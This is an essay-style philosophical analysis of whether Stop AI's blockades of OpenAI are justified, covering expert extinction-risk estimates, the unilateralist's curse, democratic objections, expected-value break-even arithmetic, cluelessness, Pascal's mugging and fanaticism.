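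Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the researchers in the 2023 survey. The models probably learned their answers partly from published surveys of experts, so they should not be counted as 241 independent estimates. Human experts also read one another's estimates, so a thousand of their answers may contain far fewer than a thousand independent judgements.

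A low average forecast can also depend on people acting to reduce the danger. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If governments adopted those rules only because people protested, the low forecast would not be a reason to avoid protesting.

### The unilateralist's curse

A further problem arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each decides by her own estimate of whether the action is good. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse.

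Suppose a blockade would do more harm than good, and twenty people are each deciding independently whether to start one. Each has only a 5 per cent chance of overrating the danger so badly that she goes ahead. The chance that all twenty hold back is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so there is about a 64 per cent chance that somebody starts the blockade. With a hundred people, the chance is over 99 per cent. This can happen without anyone being reckless. The most alarmed person acts, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that she has overrated the danger.

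A participant in an online discussion, *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action*, applied this to blockading OpenAI. The participant feared that a blockade could turn the company's engineers against safety work, polarise the public and make people associate the problem with killer robots. These effects would harm everyone who works on AI safety, including those who had thought the blockade a bad idea. The participant advised talking to a larger group first and listening to their arguments. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest similar remedies, such as pooling judgements or becoming more reluctant to act alone.

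The problem is probably smaller for Stop AI than in the numerical example. Its members discuss their plans, so they can talk each other out of a sit-in. A short blockade is also fairly easy to recover from if it proves to be a mistake, unlike burning down a data centre. The remedies also have a drawback, because if everyone defers to the majority, nobody acts on a danger that only a few people have noticed.

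The same participant thought that protests against fossil fuel companies were less exposed to the curse. Experts widely agree that more atmospheric carbon dioxide is harmful, but not that AI will cause extinction. There have also been so many climate protests that another is unlikely to shape the debate, and even clumsy climate policies often reduce emissions a little. A climate protester can point to measured warming and past harm without relying much on a private estimate.

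But that agreement doesn't extend to the claim that climate change will kill everyone, so a climate activist who blocked a road on that ground would be in much the same position as Stop AI. Another participant pointed out that people can support a moratorium on AI without expecting extinction. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. An AI protester who cited harms of that kind would have far more expert support, but L, the loss she hoped to prevent, would be far smaller.

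### Should a democracy decide?

People who disagree about a risk still have to live under the same policy. Elections and legislatures let them choose that policy while giving each person a say. The democratic objection to disruptive protest is that activists who block a door are trying to give their own estimate of the risk more weight than everyone else's. Climate blockades have attracted this criticism, which the philosopher Francisco García-Gibson discusses in *Undemocratic Climate Protests*.

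The objection is strongest when protesters try to make an activity too burdensome to continue, whatever voters think. It is weaker when they mainly want attention, because voters and legislators can then listen and still say no. Stop AI's sit-in had elements of both, since its members wanted to obstruct OpenAI but chained an office that was closed.

It is also unclear what estimate a democratic process would accept. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults polled by YouGov in October 2025 thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The public seems more frightened than the researchers, although respondents face no consequences for their answers and "somewhat likely" does not specify a probability. A citizens' assembly that heard both Hubinger and LeCun might reach a more considered view.

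People who agreed on the risk could still disagree about policy, because some might accept a 10 per cent risk for the technology's benefits. In a poll cited in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, 83 per cent of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing it down, which is well short of the permanent ban that Stop AI wants.

Climate activists also answer the objection by pointing out that emissions from one country harm foreigners and future people who cannot vote there. This argument applies at least as well to AI, since extinction would kill people in Nairobi as surely as people in San Francisco, but only people in San Francisco can vote for the legislators who might restrain OpenAI. It gives protesters a reason to speak for people who have no vote, though those people did not choose the protesters either.

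Protesters can also reply that AI companies impose their own estimate of the risk on everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls reducing that risk "a global priority", but their companies kept developing AI. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. If he is right, these companies are exposing eight billion people to that risk because they themselves have judged it better to go ahead.

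The unilateralist's curse applies to AI companies as well as to protesters. If several companies could each build a superintelligence, and one would be enough to kill everyone, the company that worries least will decide for the rest. If that company underestimates the risk, the harm would be far greater than the harm from a mistaken sit-in.

A company could answer that its work is legal, and that if it stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. Legality matters, but legislators have not accepted the company's estimate of the danger just by leaving AI mostly unregulated. The protesters' reply is therefore a good answer to a company that complains about people acting on private estimates, but it doesn't justify the burden on the courier, who has not imposed an estimate on anybody.

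## Does expected value justify a blockade?

Stop AI's members describe a blockade as a small harm done to prevent a far greater one. Outside the San Francisco courthouse, Reichstadter told reporters that he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes" because his children's lives were at stake, according to Levy. The group announced its plan in a press release before a sit-in on 21 October 2024, and one of its organisers explained it further in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. Members would sit in front of OpenAI's gate, return each time the police released them, and eventually plead necessity in court.

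The press release claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly blockading offices and data centres. The organiser made the weaker claim that blockades would be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention, but that many communities would then have to act together to restrict the data, work and hardware that AI companies need. A contributor to *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action* hoped that publicity and moral outrage would make a government moratorium politically possible.

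Any one blockade has only a slim chance of setting all this off. In *Correspondence*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) argued against ignoring chances merely because they are tiny. He was replying to writers who thought that even someone trying to do as much good as possible should ignore them, and so had no reason to vote or support a revolutionary movement. Parfit asked whether a nuclear engineer could ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Most of us think not, because the number of people roughly offsets the small chance. If that is right, a slim chance of helping to save eight billion people might justify quite a lot of inconvenience.

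### The break-even calculation

To compare lost hours with lost lives, we need a common unit, and governments already use money. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* how officials find out what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death. Officials ask people directly, or look at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of preventing one death was $11.8 million in 2021.

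Economists have applied this method to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. This figure leaves out future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider a $400 billion package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only American lives, and discounting them heavily because the benefit comes later, they value this reduction at $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans already alive, so the package would be worth its cost even if we ignored everyone born later.

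Now take an imaginary blockade that costs 300 people $100 each in lost time, and costs the city $20,000 in policing. Its total cost, C, is $50,000. This is probably much more than Stop AI's blockade cost in February 2025, when the office was closed. The loss from extinction, L, is eight billion lives at $10 million each, or 8 × 10¹⁶ dollars. The break-even risk reduction is the point at which the expected benefit equals the cost:

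C ÷ L = 50,000 ÷ (8 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹³

That is about one in 1.6 trillion. If the blockade lowers the probability of extinction by more than this, its expected benefit exceeds its cost. How large a share of the danger it has to remove depends on how large the danger was to begin with:

| Probability of extinction | Share of the danger the blockade must remove |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | one part in 160 billion |
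| 0.1 per cent | one part in 1.6 billion |
| 0.01 per cent | one part in 160 million |
| one in a million | one part in 1.6 million |

For expected value to justify a blockade, the blockade must remove some minimum share of the risk of catastrophe. That share is a hundred times larger for someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent than for someone who puts it at 10 per cent. But both shares are so small that it is hard to see why anyone would think a blockade could remove the smaller and not the larger. The disagreement between worried and relaxed experts therefore hardly affects whether expected value justifies a blockade.

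Assuming a lower value for a life doesn't help a critic much either. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, also multiplies the value of one life by the world's population. It criticises the American judge Richard Posner for using only $50,000 per life in a similar calculation, arguing that an improbable danger doesn't make a life worth less. Posner's figure would raise the break-even risk reduction for our blockade 200-fold, but only to one in eight billion.

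The calculation doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay L. This answers a more natural complaint, that L is absurd because it is hundreds of times what the whole world produces in a year. The $10 million figure comes from people's willingness to pay for small reductions in risk, and a blockade offers, at best, a very small reduction.

### What if the blockade makes things worse?

So far this section has assumed that the blockade could only help or do nothing. Jones makes a similar assumption about spending on AI safety. In his simulations, spending a whole year's national output eliminates anywhere from none to 99 per cent of the removable risk, but never increases the risk. That assumption may be fair for most safety research, but it is a poor one for protest.

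A protest can increase the danger through backlash. In a press release, Stop AI put the probability that human-level AI would cause extinction at over 99 per cent. One reader replied that the release would "hurt your cause", because people would check what experts think, find that hardly any accept this figure, and dismiss the group as cranks. If those people also dismissed more careful warnings, the protest would have made regulation less likely.

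Protesters could also do harm by slowing down one company, since a less careful rival may take the lead. An activist's essay, *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions*, argues that if OpenAI had to shrink, this would "reset expectations across the industry". That could happen if investors lost confidence in AI companies in general, but losing an afternoon's work wouldn't force a company to shrink. Similarly, a government that gives in to protesters may leave development to a worse government. In the discussion of direct action, one participant responded to this concern by proposing a global movement to press many governments at once.

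Suppose the blockade has a 25 per cent chance of lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion, a 25 per cent chance of raising it by one in a billion, and otherwise no effect. The good and bad effects cancel out, so the expected benefit is zero, and the blockade isn't worth $50,000 or any other amount.

Now make the protesters slightly more optimistic, with a 30 per cent chance of helping and a 20 per cent chance of doing harm:

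d = (0.30 × 10⁻⁹) − (0.20 × 10⁻⁹) = 10⁻¹⁰

Multiplying this by L gives an expected benefit of $8 million, 160 times the cost. If the two percentages were swapped, the blockade would do $8 million of expected harm. The blockade breaks even if the chance of helping exceeds the chance of harm by only about 0.06 percentage points. Whether expected value justifies it depends on this difference, and nobody can estimate a protest's effects that precisely.

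The size of each possible effect matters as well as its probability. A blockade might have an 80 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a billion and a 20 per cent chance of raising it by five in a billion. It would probably help, yet its expected effect would be $16 million of harm. A group could run several such protests, see nothing go wrong, and still be making a mistake.

Better estimates of the danger don't settle whether a blockade is justified. If the probability of extinction is half what we thought, both the good and the harm that a protest might do are roughly half as large, so the expected value shrinks but keeps the same sign. People who disagree about blockades may therefore learn more from arguing about backlash than about whether the risk is 10 per cent or 1 per cent.

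### Does ignorance cancel out?

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives a reason to be careful about counting a blockade's effect on the risk as zero just because nobody knows whether it helps. Every act has consequences that nobody can foresee. A courier delayed by a blockade may miss her train, meet a stranger on the platform and become the ancestor of a tyrant. But she might just as easily have met that stranger by catching the train. If we have no reason to expect one rather than the other, we can treat them as equally likely, and they cancel out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

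Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. *Summary of Cluelessness by Hilary Greaves* explains that it arises when there are specific reasons to think one act will have systematically better consequences than another, specific reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Blockades seem to fit this description, because publicity is a specific reason to expect good effects and backlash is a specific reason to expect bad ones. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the two balanced exactly.

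A protester who admits this might say only that the blockade's effect on the probability of extinction lies somewhere between lowering it by one in a billion and raising it by one in a billion. In money, that is anything from $80 million of benefit to $80 million of harm. She can't use expected value to decide until she picks a number in that range, and the number she picks will determine nearly all of the answer. She could look to the record of other movements. *Do protests work?*, a review of the strongest studies, puts 90 per cent confidence in the claim that protests work in certain contexts, but finds it unclear how well the results generalise. This gives her some reason to favour a positive number, though a few people chaining an AI company's door may be too unlike the protests in those studies for the results to apply.

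### Can anyone estimate so small a number?

Shulman and Thornley suggest thinking about small reductions in risk by imagining an enormous set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in what we are unsure about. They claim that their $400 billion package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds, which they regard as a low bar. To break even, our blockade would have to save, on balance, one world in 1.6 trillion. That fraction is far smaller, but we cannot tell whether it is a low bar, because nobody has a feel for odds of one in 1.6 trillion the way people have some sense of one in 1,000.

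The alternative is to multiply a treaty's effect on the risk by the chance that a blockade secures the treaty. Suppose an international treaty would cut the probability of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent, and one blockade has a one in 10 million chance of making the difference to whether governments sign. The expected risk reduction is then 0.05 × 10⁻⁷, or five in a billion. That is worth $400 million, 8,000 times the cost of the blockade. But the one in 10 million figure is invented, and a sceptic could cancel the benefit by assuming an equal chance that the blockade discredits a campaign that would otherwise have won the treaty.

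Defenders of protest may point out that voters face similar odds. Parfit used an estimate that one vote has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was

(average benefit per American × 200 million) ÷ 100 million

or twice the average benefit. Voting was worthwhile if that candidate's victory would benefit the average American by more than half of what it cost to vote. Parfit thought one would have to be "pretty cynical" to doubt this. If it makes sense to vote on such odds, the argument runs, it makes sense to sit in front of a door on them.

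The comparison with voting shows that a tiny chance can be worth acting on, but the chance that a vote is decisive is much easier to estimate than the chance that a blockade works. Votes have a known effect under published rules, and forecasters can use polls and past results. Even so, Parfit warned that the estimate is difficult. A voter may be wrong about which candidate is better, but she knows that her vote makes her candidate more likely to win. A protester who is right about the danger from AI may still not know whether blocking a door makes regulation more or less likely.

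### One blockade or a whole campaign?

Activists can reply that it is a mistake to judge one blockade on its own. Nobody asks whether a single sit-in ended segregation, and Stop AI planned from the start to return to the gate repeatedly. Perhaps only the campaign as a whole has to do more good than harm.

Suppose 200 blockades cost $50,000 each, or $10 million altogether. The campaign breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about one in eight billion. The effect of a whole campaign is also easier to think about than that of a single blockade, because a historian can compare it with what earlier campaigns changed. Separate calculations for each protest can also miss how the protests affect one another. The first few blockades might achieve nothing on their own, or even annoy people, while gathering the supporters who make the later ones effective.

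But an act's value depends on the difference it makes compared with the alternatives, so the protesters can't divide the campaign's success by 200 and credit each blockade with an equal share. Parfit (1984) called this the share-of-the-total view and listed it among common mistakes in moral mathematics. If a government would have given in after 150 blockades, the last 50 achieved nothing, though they cost 15,000 people $100 each. Nobody knows in advance where that point lies, so the protesters at each blockade, like the voter, have to consider the chance that theirs will be the one that makes the government give in.

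Parfit also thought that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes almost no difference by itself. Activists could likewise argue that a blockade is right because it belongs to a set of acts that together do good. I see no objection to that in principle, but the argument works only if the set does good, and a critic who expects backlash will say that 200 blockades do at least 200 times the damage of one.

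The campaign also has to exist, so five people can't justify a blockade by pointing to what a mass movement would achieve if somebody organised one. The members of a campaign also decide repeatedly whether to continue. After the tenth blockade, they can look at how the public and politicians have reacted and ask what an eleventh would add. If the first ten made matters worse, the original plan for 200 is no reason to continue.

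### The benefits that a delay would postpone

The $50,000 covers only the blockade's costs on the day. If protests eventually slow down AI, they also delay any benefits it would bring. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to having a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that turned out well might prevent many of these deaths.

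Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent all deaths. A one-year delay would then lead to the deaths of about 62 million people, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If we count every life equally, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent might well believe that a year of safety research could remove a thirteenth of it. But if the risk is only 0.1 per cent, the delay isn't justified even if it removes the danger entirely.

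So the probability of extinction does matter once these benefits are included. A single blockade is very unlikely to cause a year's delay, but that reduces the expected lives lost and the expected lives saved by the same proportion. If the delay would do more harm than good, a protest that makes it slightly more likely also does more harm than good in expectation.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban, which is even harder to defend on these assumptions. In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it goes well. Building it at once raises their life expectancy if the probability that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, because even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. If safety research makes AI less dangerous over time, Bostrom finds that waiting is often better, but usually only for a few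 years. He also warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In its baseline case, society should develop transformative AI only if the probability of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent, even though the technology would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year. The gap between 97 and 0.28 per cent comes largely from what each model counts as the benefit. People who are already comfortable gain relatively little from becoming many times richer, so wealth justifies a much smaller risk of death than centuries of extra healthy life would. Whether a delay would do much harm therefore depends a great deal on whether AI would cure ageing,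 which nobody knows.

### Trust in the law and other uses of the time

Blockades might also weaken people's willingness to obey laws they disagree with. That would be a problem for Stop AI, because a ban on AI would work only if companies that thought it foolish obeyed it anyway. A short, peaceful sit-in may have no such effect. But if it encouraged other groups to block doors for worse reasons, the harm could easily exceed $50,000, and the simple calculation omits it.

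The calculation also omits what the activists could have done instead. This omission doesn't affect whether a blockade is proportionate, but it matters to anyone who wants to do the most expected good. If a blockade has an expected benefit of $8 million, and the same people could have produced an expected $20 million by spending the day lobbying legislators, then choosing the blockade forgoes $12 million in expected benefit. Passing the break-even test is a very weak reason to choose a blockade, because almost anything with a slight chance of reducing the risk would pass it too.

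### Do future generations settle the matter?

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. *The Black Hole Case* includes them by multiplying $129,000, an estimate of the value of one year of life, by the world's population and the number of years the Earth has left. With eight billion people and a billion years, L is about 10²⁴ dollars. The break-even risk reduction for our blockade falls to roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁰, less than a ten-millionth of the earlier figure.

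Counting future people also makes delay easier to justify. Bostrom (2003) calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts them fully, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The 62 million deaths from a year's delay are still terrible, but they are a tiny fraction of the lives at stake. He reaches a very different conclusion in his 2026 paper because he considers only the interests of people who already exist. A permanent ban could still be a mistake on the 2003 view if people turned out to need advanced AI to survive other dangers.

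Some utilitarians would question whether extinction would leave the future empty. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that the usual case for delay depends on ethical assumptions that are not strictly utilitarian. A utilitarian could defend delay by assuming, for example, that the AIs we create won't be conscious in a way that matters morally. If they are conscious in that way and live good lives, a world without humans might still contain a great deal of value, and L would be smaller than it looks.

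Shulman and Thornley have a more practical reason for leaving future generations out. If their non-existence would be an overwhelming loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept this. A larger L also multiplies the harm from a counterproductive blockade as much as the benefit from a successful one. If a protest is slightly more likely to provoke a backlash than to bring about useful regulation, counting a billion years of future people strengthens the case against it.

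## Would the same reasoning justify almost any disruption?

The break-even calculation works for any amount of damage, however large. Suppose protesters did a billion dollars of damage instead of $50,000. With L still at 8 × 10¹⁶ dollars, they would break even by lowering the probability of extinction by

10⁹ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁶) = 1.25 × 10⁻⁸

or one in 80 million. Someone who puts that probability at 10 per cent would only have to believe that the damage removed one part in eight million of the danger. A chain on a door and a fire in a data centre differ in this calculation only in the size of the numbers, and the fire might even come out ahead, since destroying computers seems likelier to slow AI down than blocking an empty office. A person's death would enter the calculation as just another $10 million of cost.

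The escalation objection is that if expected value justifies a sit-in, it also seems to justify acts that nearly all AI protesters reject. Reichstadter promised to do "whatever it nonviolently takes", but the limit to nonviolence doesn't come from the expected-value calculation. Some people have already gone further than sit-ins. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that protesters ransacked an AI lab in September 2026 and left graffiti calling on people to "burn the data centers".

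### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call a purer form of this problem Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows (^) are shorthand for very fast-growing numbers. Even 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but by writing a few more symbols he can increase the number of victims much faster than his threat loses credibility, so the expected loss from refusing is enormous. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, though he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that an AI built to follow such calculations would lack the human instinct to dismiss the stranger.

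*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes an attempt to rob Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back 2,000 times its contents the next day. Pascal sensibly refuses, because the more the man promises, the less likely he is to have the money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this figure, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 happy days for the loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

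A mugger who can choose the prize after hearing the odds can always name one large enough to outweigh the doubt. AI protesters can't do quite the same, because only eight billion people are alive to save. They come closer if they count future generations, which raised L to about 10²⁴ dollars. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a stranger in a pub who wants a free pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, rather than magic, and on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. At that value of L, a $10 pint breaks even if buying it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 10²³.

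### The devil's 50,000 trades

Giving in to the mugger looks foolish, but it is surprisingly hard to find a principle that lets us refuse. The view at issue is called fanaticism, and it is a claim about value, not temperament. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any modest certain good and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some finite prize so large that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the certain good.

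Expected value implies fanaticism if prizes can be unlimitedly valuable. But there is also an argument for it that doesn't assume expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell it as a story about someone on her deathbed:

1. God gives her a ticket that is good for one more year of happy life.
2. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for 10 years and works with probability 0.999. This seems a much better ticket, so she accepts.
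3. He offers 100 years with probability 0.999², which is only about 0.1 per cent lower. She accepts again, for the same reason.
4. He keeps going, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.
5. After 50,000 trades she holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. She dies that night.

If every ticket was better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the last ticket was better than the first. The same kind of sequence can start from any certain good and end at any probability above zero, so the conclusion is fanaticism. In Wilkinson's version, saving 10 billion strangers with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one for certain, and each later option, which saves far more people with a slightly lower probability, seems better than the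 one before.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up transitivity or refuse one of the trades. Refusing a trade means holding that, at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a slight drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this view timidity.

Timidity has odd consequences. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of switching on, and will save 1,000 people if it does. An engineer offers an upgrade that would make the machine save 10,000 people in 99 per cent of the cases where it switches on, and 999 in the rest. Surely we should take the upgrade. Another upgrade raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the rare number to 998, and we should take that too. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and in the rare case it saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that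 this machine is no better than the original, although every upgrade was an obvious improvement.

Some ways of rejecting fanaticism also make our choices depend on ancient history. If the world's value has an upper limit, the better life was in ancient Egypt, the closer the world already is to that limit and the less our actions now matter. Wilkinson finds it absurd that someone deciding how to help people today would first have to consult an Egyptologist.

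Fanaticism also has odd consequences. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic can construct a gamble that is better than all its possible results, so whatever she won, she would rather have an unplayed ticket for the same gamble. She must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas regard every way out of the paradox as unpalatable. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality.

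Even if fanaticism is correct, I don't think it's enough to justify disruptive AI protest. It implies that some finite benefit is large enough for even a tiny chance of it to outweigh a guaranteed harm. It doesn't imply that a one-in-80-million chance of saving eight billion lives outweighs a particular harm. To reach that conclusion, protesters also need a rule for weighing probability against value, such as expected value.

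### Can we ignore tiny probabilities?

Perhaps we should treat a small enough probability as zero. The philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this idea, and Wilkinson replies to both.

Smith argues that people have limited time and brainpower, so decision rules must allow a margin of error. We may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so we should also be allowed to ignore those with a probability near zero. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore anything below one in a million, we may ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. He adds that the version Smith seems to prefer lets the cut-off vary from one choice to another, and so doesn't rule out fanaticism.

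Monton points out that we only live once. Maximising expected value works well for someone who makes the same bet many times, because her wins and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one in a trillion bet. Wilkinson finds this fairly persuasive when people are deciding about their own lives. But he replies that how the whole world goes is what matters morally, and that enough people make decisions for some of their long shots to succeed. That reply seems weaker for extinction. We can expect a few successes from thousands of independent long shots, but thousands of blockades against one danger may all fail together, for instance because the danger was never real.

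Another problem with a cut-off is that whether we ignore an outcome depends on how specifically we describe it. Suppose the probability of extinction from AI is one in 1,000, and we ignore anything below one in a million. Extinction is above the cut-off. But we could divide it into 10,000 more specific scenarios, such as extinction by an engineered virus in a particular month, each with a probability of one in 10 million. If we ignored each scenario because it falls below the cut-off, we would end up ignoring a one in 1,000 chance that everyone dies.

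Beckstead and Thomas suggest a fix, which they call tail discounting. It ranks all outcomes together from worst to best, instead of looking at each separately, then sets aside a small amount of probability at each end and uses it only to break ties. Dividing extinction into 10,000 scenarios now makes no difference, because they all sit together at the bad end and their combined probability is far larger than the amount set aside.

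The repaired version still gives strange results near the cut-off. A chance just below the cut-off of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating a single good life. It also still lets in some long shots. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 counts in full, so a large enough prize would justify sacrificing almost anything for it. Beckstead and Thomas see no way to set the cut-off so that it excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

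### Is there a limit to how bad things can get?

Another way to answer the mugger's argument is to put a limit on value. If a few billion happy days are nearly as good as life can get, 1,000 quadrillion are hardly any better, and Pascal can reasonably refuse to hand over his wallet.

A similar limit on badness would restrain protesters only if we set it very low. Suppose things could get no worse than the deaths of 100 million people. L would fall to 10¹⁵ dollars, and a billion dollars of damage would have to lower the probability of extinction by one in a million rather than one in 80 million. But then a disaster that killed all eight billion people would be no worse than one that killed 100 million. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on badness, because an extra year of misery does not seem any less bad for coming after many others. A more believable limit, somewhere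 above the loss of everyone now alive, would restrain people who count a billion years of descendants, but it would not change the figure of one in 80 million.

### Does caution favour the protesters?

Risk aversion can be a reason to take a long shot. A homeowner buys fire insurance *because* she is risk-averse, even though she is certain to pay the premium and will probably get nothing back. A risk-averse person would rather save 10 lives for certain than toss a coin to save either nine or 11, but that doesn't necessarily mean she would oppose a blockade, which is certain to do some harm and will almost certainly achieve nothing.

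The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which Beckstead and Thomas describe, can support either reaction. On this theory, a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. One simple way is to square the probability of getting something better than the worst outcome. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving AI, someone who does this treats it as 81 per cent.

Suppose a blockade lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion. That reduction is worth $80 million by ordinary expected value. Caution raises the value to about $144 million, because the cautious person uses the squared chance of survival, which rises by about 1.8 in a billion.

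Now suppose she applies the same caution to her own contribution. The worst outcome is that the blockade achieves nothing, and it has a one in a billion chance of doing better. Squaring that chance gives one in a billion billion, which makes the blockade worth eight cents.

So the answer depends on whether the protester is cautious about what happens to the world or about whether her protest makes a difference. When everyone's life is at stake, caution about what happens to the world seems more appropriate to me, since the goal is for people to survive, whoever saves them. But a protester who has to explain to a courier why she wasted his morning may reasonably care about whether her protest makes a difference.

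### Which probability is tiny?

A Pascal's mugging requires both very high stakes and a very small probability. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* says that people misuse the term for anything with high stakes. It compares the case for reducing existential risk to the case for voting, which hardly anyone regards as a mugging. In both cases, the stakes are believable, but the chance that one person's act will decide the outcome is tiny. The figure below for the blockade's effect is invented and comes from the earlier example of slightly optimistic protesters.

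| | Probability that the stakes are real | Probability that one act makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over Pascal's wallet | one in 10 quadrillion | one in 10 quadrillion |
| Voting for an American president | close to certain | one in 100 million |
| Blockading an AI company | 10 per cent, for the median researcher | one in 10 billion |

Suppose we ignore probabilities below one in a million. If we apply this cut-off to the probability of the catastrophe, it rules out the mugger's offer but not the blockade, because even a one in 10,000 chance of extinction is well above it. The cut-off then has no further effect on the calculation. The blockade is still worth $8 million, and a billion dollars of damage is still justified if it lowers the risk by more than one in 80 million.

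If we apply the cut-off to the act's effect instead, the blockade is worth nothing. So is a vote, which is a reason to doubt that the cut-off belongs there. The splitting problem also comes back. Suppose activists hold 20,000 blockades, each of which lowers the risk by one in 10 billion. Each is worth nothing under the cut-off, but together they lower the risk by two in a million, which is above the cut-off and worth $160 billion, for a total cost of $1 billion.

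A worse problem for anyone who hopes this cut-off will prevent escalation is that it discourages small protests first. More drastic acts may have larger effects, or the people planning them may think so. An activist who believed that burning down a data centre would lower the risk by one in 100,000 would conclude that the cut-off allowed the fire but not the sit-in.

Tail discounting supports applying the cut-off to the catastrophe, because it ranks the ways the world might turn out. On that view, the comparison with Pascal's mugging is fair only for people who think extinction from AI is about as likely as the mugger having magic powers. For everyone else, the problem with the blockade is still that it may do more harm than good.

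### Brakes that don't depend on the odds

None of these changes to the arithmetic reliably rules out the fire while allowing the sit-in. But fanaticism is a view about which prospects are *better*, and a person may not always be allowed to bring about the better one. Beckstead and Thomas restrict their argument to cases where no rights are violated, and they don't commit to the view that we ought always to choose the best prospect. In Wilkinson's main example, giving $2,000 to a malaria charity is certain to save a life. Even if a man knows that his neighbour's savings would do far more good there than in the bank, he isn't allowed to steal them.

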